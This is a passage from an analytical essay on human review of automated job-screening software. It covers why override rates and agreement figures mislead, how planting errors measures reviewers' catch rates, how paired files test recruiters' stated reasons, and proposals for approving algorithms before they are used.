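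| Explanations of scores | Tested | Mixed, and sometimes harmful when the advice is wrong |
| Enough time for each file | Proposed for hiring | Aviation research links time pressure to automation bias |
| Better-designed jobs | Proposed | Workshops and general work psychology |
| Protection for reviewers who override | Proposed | Interviews in which professionals put their company's interests first |
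| A second reviewer | Proposed for hiring | No results from job screening |
| Three layers of oversight | Proposed | Worked through on paper in four fields |
| Audits and random samples | Proposed as safeguards | Can measure how often reviewers agree with software |
| Planted test cases | Used at airports, proposed for screening | No results from job screening |
| Feedback from people affected | Proposed | No test of its effect on review |

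Reviewers' good intentions are the hardest condition to secure through design. In Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, according to the EDPS, many staff processed debt notices without proper review because managers set volume targets. The staff had the power to stop a notice and, in theory, knew enough to do so. A better interface wouldn't have helped much while the targets stayed in place.

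### Who should be able to change what

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes one way the ICO suggested dividing the work. Software could assess measurable things such as years of experience, while the reviewer assesses skills that an application form can't capture. To assess those skills, the reviewer needs information that the software doesn't use. This division is sensible, but it leaves open who decides how much a year of experience should count.

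The powers that reviewers and model owners hold suggest how to divide the work between them. Reviewers should handle facts and individual circumstances. They need the original documents, time to contact an applicant, and authority to correct an entry or override a result without asking permission. Questions about the model's weights, target and threshold should go to a body that can change the model or stop the employer from using it. If a vendor owns the model, the employer needs a contract that obliges the vendor to respond.

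That body needs more than technicians, because only the employer can decide whether time spent caring for a parent should count against an applicant. The EDPS would also give workers' representatives and affected communities a say in the design of hiring systems.

When reviewers repeatedly override the model on the same ground, the issue should go to the body that can change the model. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that an employer sets the limit at five such overrides a month, and recruiters reverse eight rejections of people who had been caring for relatives. The body then has a month to change the model, adopt a rule for carers, or refuse and explain why in writing. The written explanation is important because a recruiter can give it to the next applicant, who can then respond to it.

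If reviewers settled such disputes themselves, results would depend on who reviewed the file, since recruiters may disagree about whether to excuse a carer's employment gap. But overrides alone won't show the body every problem. If all the recruiters dislike employment gaps, none will override the software for penalising them. The body therefore also needs the checks on the model's predictions described earlier.

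### What an override rate can't show

Reviewers may not spend their time on the decisions where applicants need it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects a low scorer with a click. The following example therefore concerns rejections.

The share of rejections that reviewers overturn does not show whether they reviewed carefully. Suppose an employer's reviewers see 2,000 rejections a month and overturn 20, or 1%. The software may have made 20 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught. It may instead have made 400, in which case they missed at least 380. They might also have picked the 20 files at random.

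High agreement between reviewers and an algorithm is equally ambiguous, as it was in Poland's job centres. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit cited by the EDPS.

Time records can show that reviewers rushed, but even long hours don't prove that they noticed anything. At six minutes a file, 2,000 files take 200 hours, which is more than one full-time recruiter can work in a normal month. If the reviewers logged only 20 hours, they spent an average of 36 seconds on each file and can't have read much.

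*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements that give only the appearance of control. It recommends measuring the quality of overrides and how often reviewers escalate problems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. An employer could complete a checklist by training reviewers, warning them about overtrust and giving them a stop button, and still not know whether they catch errors.

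### Planting errors

The employer can test the review by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It invents 100 applicants who would pass if the software read their files correctly. It then makes the software misread one item in each file, as it misread Applicant A's temporary contract, so that the score falls below the threshold. The CV still shows the correct information. The employer mixes these files with the month's 2,000 real rejections. Reviewers know that the employer runs such tests but not which files are invented.

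The ICO's *Human review*, a section of its audit guidance, lists as one option "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The EDPS recommends a method from airport security for keeping reviewers alert. Airports add false images of weapons and other threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tell screeners immediately whether they missed one.

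Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 100 planted errors. Someone else then rechecks the 20 real rejections they overturned, and finds that 15 of these overturns corrected a genuine error. If reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones:

catch rate = 30 / 100 = 0.30

real errors present = 15 / 0.30 = 50

real errors remaining = 50 − 15 = 35

About 35 people therefore lost their chance that month because of errors that the review missed. With only 100 planted files, the catch rate is uncertain:

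0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.21 to 0.39

That gives between 38 and 71 real errors, of which 23 to 56 remain. The reviewers may also have been lucky or unlucky with the real files, which widens the range to roughly 30 to 84 errors, with 15 to 69 remaining. Even at the low end, the reviewers missed about as many errors as they corrected.

The calculation depends heavily on planted errors being as hard to catch as real ones. If the planted errors were easier to catch and reviewers catch only 10% of real errors, there were 150 real errors and 135 remain. If the planted errors were harder to catch and reviewers catch 50% of real errors, there were 30 and 15 remain.

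Realistic errors for testing reviewers are difficult to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI systems that review psychology papers. The test began with 100 planted errors, ten in each paper, based on a list of 62 types. These were so basic that the AI systems found them easily, which made the test useless. Making better errors required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. People may struggle with different errors than AI systems do, but omissions are probably harder to notice in hiring too, where a missing job is less obvious than an impossible date. An employer can also copy errors revealed by past complaints, though these will tend to be errors that were noticeable enough for somebody to complain about.

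Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare, and adding 100 planted errors to 2,000 files that already contain 50 would raise the error rate from 2.5% to about 7%. Planting ten a month would keep the rate near 3%, but the employer would need ten months to reach 100.

The employer should also include some rejections it knows to be correct, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error. These reviewers overturned 30% of the planted files and only 1% of the real ones, so they weren't overturning everything.

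The employer can then use the test to improve its review. It might add a note listing jobs on the CV that the software didn't count, then plant another 100 errors. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 50%, the note has probably helped. A rise of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. However, the test covers only factual errors, so reviewers could catch every one even if the model predicted the wrong outcome or gave employment gaps far too much weight.

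### Testing the stated reasons

The employer can use the paired files suggested earlier to test whether the reasons reviewers write down are the ones that decided the case, which planted errors also can't show. The employer removes the stated reason from a copy of a file and sees whether the decision changes.

Suppose a recruiter writes that she rejected applicants because a licence needed for the job had expired. The employer copies their files, makes the licences valid, changes nothing else and has her review the copies. If she still rejects nearly everyone, the licence made little difference to her decisions. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for checking AI judgment in science, which starts from a verified case, introduces one known change and compares the results.

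Testing people takes more care, because they remember files and don't always decide the same way twice. The employer can change the names and wait a few weeks before resubmitting the files. It should resubmit some with the licence still expired to see how consistent the recruiter is. It should also keep the score on the screen the same, since a valid licence might raise it. Here are invented results for two recruiters who gave the same reason, with 50 files of each kind.

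| Version of the file | Rejected by first recruiter | Rejected by second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Licence expired, low score shown | 46 | 46 |
| Licence valid, low score shown | 11 | 43 |
| Licence expired, high score shown | 44 | 14 |
| Licence valid, high score shown | 8 | 11 |

The two recruiters look identical on the original files, but the changed files show that the first was responding to the licence and the second to the score. The test takes each recruiter 20 hours at six minutes a file. A difference of fewer than about ten files between two rows could be due to chance.

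Removing a recruiter's stated reason from the file to see whether the decision changes can mislead if the recruiter had two sufficient reasons. If an applicant's licence has expired and she has also failed a compulsory test, changing the file to show a valid licence won't change the decision, even if the recruiter honestly cited the expired licence. Reviewers should therefore list every reason that was sufficient by itself, so that the employer can remove them all. Some reasons, such as "not a good fit", can't be tested this way because they don't correspond to anything in the file that the employer could change.

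This test shows how a recruiter usually decides, but it can't establish what decided Applicant A's case. It also covers only part of the three-part test for reason-giving, because a recruiter might respond to a valid licence in a file but never read an applicant's reply. The employer can check this by having invented applicants send proof of a renewed licence after they are rejected. If few of them get a different result, the process for replying to a rejection doesn't work. In job screening, these tests of reasons are so far only proposals.

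### Approval before use

An employer that starts testing only after it has begun using the software learns about the 35 missed errors too late to help the people affected. Green, who criticizes oversight laws, wants public agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

Under his proposal, an agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. He would let governments ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm should have a larger role when the decision needs less discretion and the algorithm is more trustworthy. By trustworthy he means that tests have shown it to be accurate and fair at the task, and that outsiders can examine its code and data. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide alone. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, it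 can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may make decisions worse. In the remaining cases, the agency should use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves people's decisions.

The agency must also show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and continuing to track overrides after adoption. The public or an elected body must then approve the agency's report. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal and respond to public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

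The obvious objections are cost and delay. Green accepts that his process places a greater burden on agencies, and would require it only for decisions with high enough stakes. Some of the testing takes fairly little time. If each invented file takes half an hour to prepare, 100 files take 50 hours to make and ten to review, compared with 200 hours to review a month's real rejections. But Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that testing oversight takes substantial expertise in user studies, which many small employers won't have. A vendor could run one test for all its customers, though the results wouldn't apply to an employer whose reviewers had less time or fewer documents.

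Reviewing a random sample of rejections saves money and can help the model owner learn how well the software is working, but it misses most errors. Reading 200 of the 2,000 rejections takes only 20 hours. The sample would contain about five of the 50 errors, and these reviewers would catch one or two. Sampling does very little for the other 1,800 people, and the EDPS warns that errors in unreviewed cases may go unnoticed.

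Delaying good software can do harm. Judging by the child-protection trial, a year of public hearings might have left some children worse off. But a public review of the Australian debt scheme might have exposed its false assumption about earnings before anyone received a demand for money.

Laboratory tests might also make arrangements that would work look ineffective, because they usually leave out the extra information that helped reviewers in the field studies. A fair test would give practitioners the documents, colleagues and time they have at work, which would make it slower and more expensive.

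Private employers have no city council to ask. They could show the justification and test results to staff representatives, but those representatives already have jobs there, so rejected applicants would still have no say. A law could require employers to publish the results. Applicant A would then know, before deciding whether to ask for a review, that this employer's reviewers catch about three errors in ten.
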